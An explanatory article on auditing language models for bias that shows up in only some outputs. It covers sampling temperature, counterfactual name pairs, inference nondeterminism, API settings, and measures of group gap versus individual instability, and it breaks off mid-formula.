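# Auditing AI systems for bias that appears in only some of their outputs

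## Why one answer cannot show whether a system is fair

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats people differently because of their race, sex, age or another attribute that law or ethics protects. The method is older than AI. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count the call-backs. In the best-known American example, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, résumés with White-sounding names drew more call-backs than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. Auditors now run this kind of test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Major hiring platforms already use these models to screen candidates and generate recommendations, according to *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of AI-written résumé summaries. Researchers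 are also testing the models on loan applications and emergency-room triage.

A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an auditor submits the same loan application twice, first under a White-sounding name and then under a Black-sounding name, and the system approves the first and refuses the second. The difference may be due to discrimination, but the system might also have refused the first applicant on another try.

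### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

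The system then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die, picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" still comes up about 8 times in 100. The system adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities for the next position, and repeats the process until the answer ends.

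Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling, using a setting called the temperature, τ. The software divides every score *u* by τ before converting scores to probabilities, so the probability of token *i* is exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ₖ/τ) over all tokens *k*. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Mistral's *Temperature*, a developer's guide to the setting, explains that a temperature of 0 usually stands for greedy decoding, because dividing by zero is undefined. In its example, a model has to name the best mythical creature. At 0 the answer is always "Dragon", while at 0.2 an answer can begin with "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn". Sampling is more common than greedy decoding because greedy text tends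 to be generic and repetitive.

Suppose a lender's system reads a loan application and writes a short assessment ending in "approve" or "refuse". The system could write many different assessments of the same application, each with its own probability. The application's approval probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the assessments that end in "approve". Small chance differences early in an assessment can affect the decision, because every later token depends on the text so far. An assessment that happens to open with the applicant's steady income may well end differently from one that opens with a missed payment. The lender sees only one *draw*, never the approval probability. A draw is one output sampled from the system for one prompt, in a fresh context with no earlier answers.

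### What a counterfactual pair holds fixed

A *case* is the underlying application, patient vignette or question. An auditor can write several versions of a case and take as many draws from each as the budget allows. Two versions that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute form a *counterfactual pair*. If the system behaves differently on the two, the difference must come from the cue or the sampling, since nothing else in the prompt has changed.

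Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, built such pairs from medical cases. One case describes a 38-year-old with sudden flank pain. The patient is a Black woman in one version and a White man in another, and the rest of the text is identical. A second set of versions omits race and sex and gives only a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington.

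Holding everything else fixed takes some care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of emergency triage by the same two authors, left out pregnancy, prostate complaints and other conditions that a change of sex would make implausible. It also included a swap between two names from the same group, "Keisha" and "Aaliyah", to isolate the effect of the name itself. The choice of name mattered in the pain audit, where Google's Gemma 3 12B model rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from one name. On a ten-point scale, the other patients averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh, the other White male name. An auditor who used a single name per group could have mistaken an effect of the name Greg Baker for a finding about White men.

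The term "counterfactual" also overstates what the test shows. It comes from a definition of fairness that rests on a causal model of how race or sex shapes a person's circumstances. Swapping a line of text shows only whether the system reacts to that text, as *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes about its own audit of a clinical AI agent.

### One loan application under two names

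Suppose an auditor samples a system's decision on one loan application many times. The system approves it 60% of the time under name A and 52% of the time under name B. The difference between the two probabilities, A minus B, is the *group gap*, written δ for a single case. Here δ is 8 percentage points.

These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a real experiment, with 40,726 requests to five current models on lending, hiring and triage files that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the estimated gap in call-backs was 0.2 points. Readers should therefore not take the 8 points as typical of lenders' systems.

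Now suppose the auditor takes one draw under each name. The draws are independent, so the chance of each combination is a simple product.

| | System approves B (52%) | System refuses B (48%) |
|---|---|---|
| System approves A (60%) | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| System refuses A (40%) | 20.8% | 19.2% |

The two decisions differ in 28.8% + 20.8% = 49.6% of comparisons. In the other 50.4% they agree, and the auditor sees nothing wrong. The system approves only A in 28.8% of comparisons and only B in 20.8%. The difference between these two figures is the 8-point gap in approval probability. This holds for any approval probabilities *p* under A and *q* under B, because *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*. A single comparison falls in only one cell of the table, so it cannot show a difference between two cells.

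Seeing A approved and B refused is also weak evidence of bias. The unfair system would produce this result in 28.8% of comparisons, but a fair system that approves both names 56% of the time would produce it in 24.6%. An auditor who initially thought the two systems equally likely should therefore move from 50% to about 54% confidence that the system is unfair. In roughly one comparison in five, the unfair system would approve B and refuse A, wrongly suggesting bias against A.

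Counting how often the decisions differ doesn't fix the method, because two draws of A's unchanged file would differ 48% of the time, barely less than 49.6%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave their agent the same vignette of a patient with signs of a heart attack twice, and it recommended intensive care only once. In the same pilot, which had only four vignettes, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (public insurance for Americans on low incomes) changed 6 of 24 actions, while repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. Without the repeat, the 6 changes would have looked like a first finding of bias. The researchers later discovered that they had reworded one of the reference prompts along the way, so both counts may partly reflect that change, and they claim no disparity from either.

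With thousands of different applications instead of one, an auditor can detect an *average* bias from a single decision per version, provided they record which version got the worse decision. If every application behaved like the example, 58% of the differing decisions would go against B, and with enough applications the auditor could distinguish that from an even split. They still wouldn't know which applications had the gap, or how large it was on any one of them.

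### Three patterns behind an inconsistent answer

*Systematic bias* is biased treatment or content that appears in nearly every draw. One comparison usually catches it. If the system approved A 97% of the time and B 4% of the time, a single draw of each would show A approved and B refused in 93% of audits. *Intermittent bias* appears in only some draws of a prompt, and it takes two different forms. Another kind of inconsistency isn't group bias but looks the same in a single comparison.

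The loan example involves a steady shift in probability. With the prompt and settings unchanged, every request has a 60% chance of approval under name A and a 52% chance under name B, so even the applicants under name B who got their loans faced worse odds. The shift is not visible in every output, because B is approved more often than not, and sometimes when A is not.

Bias can affect more than yes-or-no answers. In longer answers, it can change the tone or what the text leaves out, and ordinary variation between answers hides these changes. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) presents a method that collects repeated responses for a group of male names and a group of female names, then compares the meaning of the two sets of responses.

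If the system instead approves both names 56% of the time, its answers are unstable but favor neither group. A single answer for each name would still differ in 49.3% of comparisons, almost exactly as often as in the unfair system. The pain audit found something close to this. When 17 model configurations answered a set of 50 clinician-written cases, changing the patient's identity changed the answer about as often as repeating the identical question did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. In the full panel of 24 configurations, none of the 1,386 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after a study-wide correction. Young and Matthews could bound differences in pain ratings tightly but differences in opioid decisions only loosely, so they may have missed a small, consistent shift in prescribing. Even if there was no such shift, patients of any group whose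 treatment depends on which answer the system happens to give can object that it is arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something that should not matter.

An AI system may change its judgement because an identity cue changed or because its output varies between runs, and a single rate of changed judgements doesn't separate the two. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) audited AI systems that grade call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57% of its judgements when the identity cue changed and none when the input stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% when the cue changed and 9.00% when the input stayed the same. The rates with a changed cue are nearly equal, but the cue accounts for Haiku's changes, while most of DeepSeek-R1's would probably have happened anyway. The study's description of Haiku as "deterministic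 but biased" goes a little far, because a count of changed judgements doesn't show whether any group was treated worse overall.

The other form of intermittent bias is rare biased content, such as a slur or stereotype that appears in, say, one answer in a thousand. An auditor who samples one answer will miss it 99.9% of the time, and one who samples a hundred will still miss it about 90% of the time. Yet a system that answers a million prompts a day would produce about a thousand such answers daily. Finding rare events requires its own methods and a great deal of text, which is why *Bias in the Tails* uses nearly a million résumé summaries.

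Modest repetition can reveal less extreme cases. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) put 448 multiple-choice questions to six older models, 20 times each. They had noticed in early runs that some prompts gave the same answer several times before occasionally giving a different one. In one set of 112 questions, the text did not contain the answer, and the correct choice was to say so. For 12 of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a stereotyped answer at least once in 20 runs. An auditor who asked each question once could have missed some of the 12. The count can't separate intermittent bias from systematic bias, though, because a question counts the same whether it got one stereotyped answer or 20.

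### The difference from testing a classifier

Much of the theory of algorithmic fairness was developed for trained classifiers. A conventional credit-scoring model computes a score from income, debts and payment history and compares it with a cut-off. The same file always gets the same score, so a model that approves A and refuses B will always do so, and one comparison per counterfactual pair is enough. Chance affects the model earlier, during training, through things like the selection and order of the data. A second training run might produce a model that refuses someone the first model approved, but once the lender has installed one of them, the decision on a given file no longer varies.

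A language model that samples its output can respond differently each time it receives the same request. An applicant whom the system refuses on Monday could submit the same file on Tuesday and get the loan. The auditor therefore has to measure the probability of each outcome, which depends on the model, its prompt and its settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate generative models, warns that two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about its fairness if they use different prompts or sampling settings.

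Temperature alone can hide or exaggerate a gap. Suppose the loan system gives its decision in a single word, with the approval probabilities above, 60% for A and 52% for B. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), it approves both every time because both probabilities are above half, so the 8-point gap disappears. If the probabilities were 54% and 46%, it would always approve A and never B, and the same 8-point gap would become a 100-point gap.

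## Fixing the system and settings to be audited

The 60% and 52% approval rates in the loan example hold only for one model, prompt and set of sampling settings, so an auditor has to fix all three before sampling any outputs.

The system to be audited usually includes more than the model. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) gave 250 synthetic résumés stereotypically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names and had five small language models summarize them. On a standard score for summary quality, every model treated the four groups almost equally. A second language model then read the summaries and acted as the hiring manager. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, the model with the best quality score, it chose White candidates for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. A check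 of summary quality alone would have missed this difference. Because the hiring manager was simulated, the size of the gap is weak evidence about real employers. Still, the lender's audit should follow the application through to the decision, including the lender's instructions to the model and any software that acts on its answer.

The auditor should keep any setting that the lender holds constant at the lender's value. If the lender or its users can change a setting, the auditor should test several values. The auditor cannot control some conditions, such as how busy the provider's servers are, and can only record when each draw took place.

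### Temperature 0 is a different decision rule

Auditors often ask for temperature 0 to get one stable answer per prompt. If a lender runs its system at temperature 1, that audit tests a decision rule no applicant faces. When the decision is a single token, "approve" or "refuse", an approval probability of *p* at temperature 1 becomes *p*^(1/τ) / (*p*^(1/τ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/τ)) at temperature τ.

| Temperature | Approval under A | Approval under B | Gap | Gap if the rates at temperature 1 were 55% and 45% |
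|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% | 15 points | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 88% | 60% | 28 points | 46 points |
| 0.1 | 98% | 69% | 29 points | 76 points |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100 points |

Lowering the temperature more than triples the 8-point gap before greedy decoding erases it. At 55% and 45% the gap only grows.

Top-p distorts the gap in a similar way. This setting restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9, the system always approves an application whose approval probability is 92%, because "approve" alone reaches the threshold. It still refuses an application at 88% in 12% of draws, so a gap of 4 points becomes a gap of 12.

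The calculation no longer works once the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. Suppose 40% of the assessments of A's file begin by mentioning a missed payment, and 15% of those end in approval. Another 30% begin with a steady income and 30% with low debts, and 90% of each end in approval. Overall, the system approves A 60% of the time. But greedy decoding starts with the most probable opening, the missed payment, and will probably go on to refuse. The greedy answer may therefore differ from the one the system gives most often, and a different name can change the whole assessment if it makes a different opening slightly more probable.

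There is some evidence that temperature hardly affects ordinary performance, but it is weak reassurance for a fairness audit. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found little effect between 0 and 1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though a temperature of 1.5 badly damaged performance in mathematics and coding. A test score averages over many questions on which the model clearly favors one answer, whereas the loan gap depends on how close two probabilities are to one half.

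If the lender runs the system at temperature 0, temperature 0 is the right setting for the audit. Even at that setting, one answer per version may not be enough.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, the result rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

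Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this reaches the user of a hosted model:

1. The service processes requests from many customers together, in a batch whose size depends on how many requests arrive at that moment.
2. The batch size affects how the software divides the model's long sums among the cores of the graphics processor (GPU). With a large batch, each core can complete whole sums alone. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the partial results.
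3. The order of addition changes, so the rounding changes, and the scores of the tokens shift slightly.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one can now come out on top. Everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different text.

An applicant's answer can therefore depend on how many strangers are using the service.

A server's answers vary because the set of requests it receives varies. If it receives exactly the same set, it will give the same answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different, common explanation, that the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this passage and disagrees with it. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

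To measure the effect, the company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations need this change: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the earlier ones). In attention, for example, the usual software may divide 1,000 items into four pieces of 250, choosing the number of pieces to keep the cores busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece instead, giving three pieces of 256 and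 one of 232 however much other work there is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Customers of a hosted service can't install the kernels, though, and the kernels don't make answers identical across GPU types or software versions.

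Those differences can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. Reasoning models also varied more in the length of their answers, because they write long texts and often come close to a tie between two tokens. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A shift of that size would be enough to reverse the decision on application B, where "approve" leads "refuse" by 52 to 48.

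Atil, Aykent and colleagues had already found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) that temperature 0 and a fixed seed did not make outputs repeatable on commercial services. They ran five models, all now old, ten times on eight sets of questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and its full text varied between runs on every question. Longer outputs were less stable. When the researchers ran the smallest model on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimizations, its output did not vary. A fixed seed could not have prevented the variation caused by rounding, because it controls only the random numbers used to pick tokens.

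More precise arithmetic or adjusted software can reduce the problem without removing it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction for differences between number formats that requires little extra computation, but notes that it does not guarantee identical outputs, so it may not be enough for anyone who needs to replay a decision exactly.

Bad scheduling can make this variation look like bias. If an auditor runs all of A's draws on a quiet night and all of B's on a busy afternoon, server load may account for part of any difference between the names. Sending the two versions in random order avoids this.

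### What current model interfaces let an auditor set

Auditors can't set the temperature of many recent commercial models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set it for GPT-5. According to a table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) from Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't accept them either.

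A request that includes these settings may fail or succeed depending on its route. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that any value other than the default now produces an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that with Sonnet 5 it silently ignores the settings and the request succeeds. An auditor who requests temperature 0 this way would get answers at the model's default settings and might report them as greedy decoding.

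Auditors of an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware and set the temperature, top-p, seed and number format. This helps them find out which settings matter, but it does not replace a test of the lender's hosted version, whose hardware and software may differ.

Reasoning effort is now often the main setting left to the user. OpenAI offers six levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", and an auditor should treat each one as a separate configuration. The setting's effect can also depend on the service that carries the request. OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for recent Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the value on. An audit that included the setting in its requests and ran across that date could have tested two configurations without any change to its own code.

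The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that the name "gpt-5.6" sends requests to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", and OpenAI could later point the name at a different model. Some models also have a dated name, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", which is the better choice for an audit. However, OpenAI plans to shut that model down on April 1, 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat an audit of it on the company's service. Default settings can change too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agent service began compacting long histories in the background unless the customer asks otherwise. Running the same reference prompts at the start, middle and end of an audit gives some chance of noticing an unannounced change.

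### Speed settings that change a bias score

Temperature is only one of the settings that can affect fairness. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba et al., 2026) studied three diffusion language models: LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, often several at once. The user can choose how many tokens to fill per step (1, 2, 4 or 8), how long a block to work on at a time (8, 32 or 128 positions), and one of two rules for which blanks to fill first. In the LLaDA models, one rule starts with the blanks where the model is most confident and the other picks at random. Together these settings give 24 configurations, which people normally choose between for speed and quality.

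The researchers gave each model 10,000 questions about pairs of people. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Half of the questions, including this one, leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The bias score for these questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones. It is 0 when the two shares are equal and 1 when every answer is stereotyped.

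All three models leaned toward stereotypes on these questions but showed little bias when the text gave the answer. Each model's score changed by more than 40% across the configurations. With temperature fixed at 0, LLaDA-8B ranged from 0.095 to 0.153 and LLaDA-1.5 from 0.111 to 0.157. The ranking of the models also changed. With blocks of 128 and one token per step, Dream-7B was the least biased under one filling rule, at 0.089, and the most biased under the other, at 0.187.

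Part of this movement may come from unusable answers. The score counts only answers in the required format, and many answers at the fastest settings were not in it. Dream-7B failed to follow the format on more than 90% of questions in several configurations, so its scores there are almost meaningless. LLaDA-8B's failure rate was below 5% in eight configurations. Its score across those eight still varied from 0.111 to 0.150, although seven of the scores were between 0.111 and 0.126. The settings therefore do affect the score, but the effect is smaller among the settings that a careful user would choose.

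Saito and colleagues then trained the models to be less biased. Fine-tuning LLaDA-8B on correct answers cut its score at the default settings from 0.123 to 0.015. But the scores across all 24 configurations became more spread out, running from 0.006 to 0.169. The highest score came from a configuration in which 41% of answers were unusable, but even without it the range would be 0.080, compared with 0.058 before training. A second method, which trains the model to match its own predictions from later and more complete drafts, lowered the scores less and left a range of 0.069. Adding a penalty for giving unequal probabilities to words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman", narrowed the range to about half of the original in some versions of this second method. The same kind of penalty widened the range when it was added to fine-tuning on LLaDA-1.5. A developer who reports a lower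 score at the default settings has therefore not shown that the model is less biased at the settings a customer uses.

The models were small, and the test measured stereotypes rather than loan decisions. The result matters to auditors mainly because a customer could change one of these settings to save time or money without suspecting that the change might affect fairness.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

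Repeated draws need to come from separate conversations, because a model's earlier answers can change its later ones. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, put 36 questions to eight models, 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times in a row within one conversation, shuffling the answer options each time. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in fresh conversations, but spread its choices almost evenly over the ten digits when it could see its earlier answers.

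The same happened, less strongly, on other questions. For random choices among four options, the probability of GPT-4o's favorite answer fell from 0.77 to 0.29, close to an even split. For questions about preferences, it fell from 0.89 to 0.68. An answer's B-score is its frequency in fresh conversations minus its frequency in the single long one. Vo and colleagues treat a high B-score as a sign of bias and a score near zero, where one answer dominates in both settings, as a sign of a genuine preference. Auditors should be careful with that reading, because if a lender's system approved A 60% of the time and B 52% of the time in both settings, every B-score would be zero despite the 8-point gap.

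Each answer in a conversation depends on those before it, so thirty turns of one conversation don't give thirty independent draws. The model might even out its decisions or repeat earlier ones for consistency, and the same file appearing under two names could reveal the test. If an applicant's file goes to the system in a fresh context, the audit has to estimate the probability of each decision in a fresh context.

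If a loan officer instead keeps one chat open all day, earlier applicants' files become part of the prompt. The auditor should then test with realistic histories and count each conversation as one unit. Zollo and colleagues found that earlier exchanges can change how models compare. They sent two Google models prompts designed to provoke offensive text about gay people, either alone or after up to five harmless exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than Gemma-2-9B when the prompts were sent alone, but better when they followed the harmless exchanges.

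### Settings that users change after the audit

An audit's findings may no longer hold after a user changes a setting. Zollo and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. They requested pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women and used a classifier to score each picture for sexual content. They varied the guidance scale, which trades novelty against closeness to known images. At 3, the four groups had similar scores, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have found nothing wrong. From about 7 upward, the pictures of Latina women scored far higher than the rest, while the scores for the other three groups barely changed.

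Whoever designs the test has the same freedom. In another of the paper's experiments, seven language models each wrote 1,000 prompts meant to elicit abuse of women, and four chatbots answered them. Llama3-8B looked the least fair of the four overall, but the fairest on the prompts from Mistral-7B. The paper uses *d-hacking*, short for discrimination hacking, to mean arriving at a test that makes a system look fair when its behavior in use is not. This can happen without intent to deceive, and readers can detect it only if auditors disclose their settings and how they chose them.

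### What an audit report must state

- The boundary of the system: the model, the full instructions, any documents or tools it can use, and the rule or person that turns its output into a decision.
- The exact model name requested and the name the service returned, with the dates and times of the first and last draws.
- The provider and every intermediary that handled the requests.
- Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and the limit on output length. For each, whether the service accepted the value, ignored it or offered no choice.
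- The reasoning mode and effort level, and the number of votes if the system combines several answers.
- For a model on the auditor's own hardware: the GPU type and number, number format, batch size, software version and whether the kernels are batch-invariant.
- Whether each draw began in a fresh context, and if not, what came before it.
- The order in which the auditor sent the versions of each case, and the results of any reference prompts.
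- How many answers were unusable, separately for each version, and what the auditor did with them.
- The lender's own settings, every difference between them and the audit's, and the results at each setting tested.
- Which settings the lender or its users can still change, and the range over which the audit's conclusion held.

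## Measuring the group gap and individual instability separately

With the settings fixed, an auditor can measure the group gap and *individual instability* separately. The group gap shows whether the system treats one group worse on average. Individual instability is how often the decision on a single case changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the random sampling or the wording of the input.

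The group gap is the average of δ, the gap on a single case, over many cases. Because δ can be positive or negative, opposite shifts cancel. If name A raises the odds by 20 points on one application and lowers them by 20 on another, the average is zero.

Instability is never negative, so it doesn't cancel out when averaged across applications. An application's self-disagreement rate is the probability that two independent draws give different decisions. If the system approves the application with probability *p*, this rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either draw could be the approval. It is 0% when the system always gives the same answer and peaks at 50% when *p* is one half.

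### Equal approval rates, unequal instability

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to assess two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, the system always approves the same 50 applicants and refuses the other 50. In group B, it approves each applicant in half of the draws. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the average gap is zero. But the self-disagreement rate is 0% in group A and 50% in group B, where anyone who applied again would have an even chance of a different answer.

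Whether this is discrimination depends on how the groups were formed. If they contain different people, group B may simply have more borderline files. But if the auditor created them by putting two different names on the same 100 files, the name changed the approval probability of every file. Compared with name B, name A raises that probability by 50 points on half of the files and lowers it by 50 points on the other half, so the average gap is zero.

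For a single yes-or-no case, the approval probability determines the self-disagreement rate. If two versions of the case have different self-disagreement rates, their approval probabilities must also differ, which means the system treats them unequally. In the loan example, the rate is 48% under name A and 49.9% under name B. Equal rates do not imply equal treatment, however. Approval probabilities of 70% and 30% are 40 points apart, but both give a self-disagreement rate of 42%.

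The flip rate mixes the two quantities. For one counterfactual pair, it equals the average of the two self-disagreement rates plus δ². In the loan example, ordinary self-disagreement accounts for 48.96 of the flip rate's 49.6 percentage points, and the name adds only 0.64 points (0.08² = 0.0064). Because squaring removes the sign, the average of δ² over many cases also includes shifts that cancel out in the average gap. In the example of 100 files under two names, self-disagreement accounts for 25 of the flip rate's 50 percentage points, and δ² accounts for the other 25 (0.5² = 0.25).

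Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this subtraction works only if the auditor subtracts the average of the two versions' self-disagreement rates. An auditor who measured name B alone would subtract 49.92% from 49.6% and get a negative number, although the 8-point gap is real.

### Classifiers that change their answers when retrained

Much of the research on instability concerns conventional classifiers, whose answers vary between training runs instead of between draws.

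A developer can usually choose among many classifiers that are almost equally accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where such classifiers disagree about individuals. Its simplest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, and the outcome is positive for people who have exactly one of the features. Four linear classifiers each get 75 people right, the most that any linear classifier can. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for every person one of the four disagrees with the other three.

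Marx and colleagues start from the most accurate classifier and consider every linear classifier whose error rate is at most, say, one percentage point higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these alternatives would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share that any single alternative would reverse. On COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

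Ambiguity is a worst-case measure because it counts a person if even one classifier gives them a different prediction. When the researchers compared 1,100 classifiers from a standard fitting method instead of searching all linear classifiers, ambiguity on COMPAS fell from 44% to 10%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also concludes that multiplicity may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because good classifiers may mostly agree even when there are many of them.

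An average is closer to what an auditor of a language model needs. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained many classifiers, usually 101, each on a different random resample of the same training data, and had them all classify the same person. If *B*₀ of the *B* classifiers predict one outcome and *B*₁ predict the other, the person's *self-consistency* is 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1)), the share of pairs of classifiers that agree. Subtracting self-consistency from 1 gives a self-disagreement rate that compares retrained classifiers instead of draws.

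On COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions were essentially coin flips. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a developer who looked only at those differences would have had no reason to suspect that so many individual predictions depended on the training sample.

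Cooper and colleagues use the term *systematic arbitrariness* for instability that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. They measure it as the average amount by which self-consistency would have to change for two groups' distributions to match. On Old Adult, a census dataset about income, the distance between men and women was 0.127, with men's predictions less consistent. Between racial groups on COMPAS it was only 0.007, and they rarely saw a large difference elsewhere.

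Marx and colleagues had found a much bigger difference in data from the same source. When they predicted rearrest for a violent crime, the choice among near-equal classifiers could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. The two findings are compatible, because the outcome, the type of classifier and the measure all differ. Some unusual classifier can change the prediction for many people in a group even if two typical classifiers disagree about them no more often than about anyone else. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists Cooper's paper among several that found unequal multiplicity across demographic groups. Cooper's paper did find it in Old Adult, but the 2024 paper omits how seldom it did so. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey, describes arbitrariness as a worse problem where it mainly affects underrepresented groups.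 I expect such cases exist, but there is little evidence that they are the norm.

Instability can also create a group gap that isn't there. The classifiers that Cooper and colleagues trained varied widely in their error rates for each group, so a researcher who tested only one or a few could easily find unfairness by chance. When they combined many classifiers and made no prediction where the classifiers disagreed too often, almost every benchmark came out close to fair, including sets of 244,107 and 576,978 mortgage records. Part of this result comes from leaving out the hardest cases. The simplest version of the method would make no prediction for almost half of the people in COMPAS.

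Closing a group gap can make instability worse. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained classifiers to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the classifiers mostly agreed. The researchers then applied a standard fairness correction to each one. The group gap shrank and accuracy fell only slightly, but for 20% of the students the prediction became comparable to a coin flip. This change was not visible in the fairness or accuracy scores. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) likewise found that whether a correction affects a particular person can depend on the run.

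Long and colleagues also prove that perfect group fairness puts no useful limit on arbitrariness. For example, twenty classifiers could each misclassify a different 5% of every group. Each classifier would be equally accurate for all groups, but every person would be misclassified by exactly one of the twenty.

### Bias and volatility across contexts

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Volatility*, brought a similar separation to language models. Their Bias-Volatility Framework measures how strongly a model associates an occupation with a gender, in sentences such as "The doctor said that [he/she]". For each context *c*, the stereotype score of a gender is

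*s*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)/*p*\*(*c*) − 1,

where *p* is the model's probability for words of that gender and *p*\* is the probability an unbiased model would give, here one half. The framework then takes the larger of the two genders' scores, counting negative scores as zero. Call this step *J*. The risks for one occupation are

- total risk: *r* = the average of *J*(*s*(*c*)) over contexts
- bias risk: *r*ᵇ = *J*(the average of *s*(*c*) over contexts)
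- volatility risk: *r*ᵛ = *r* − *r*ᵇ

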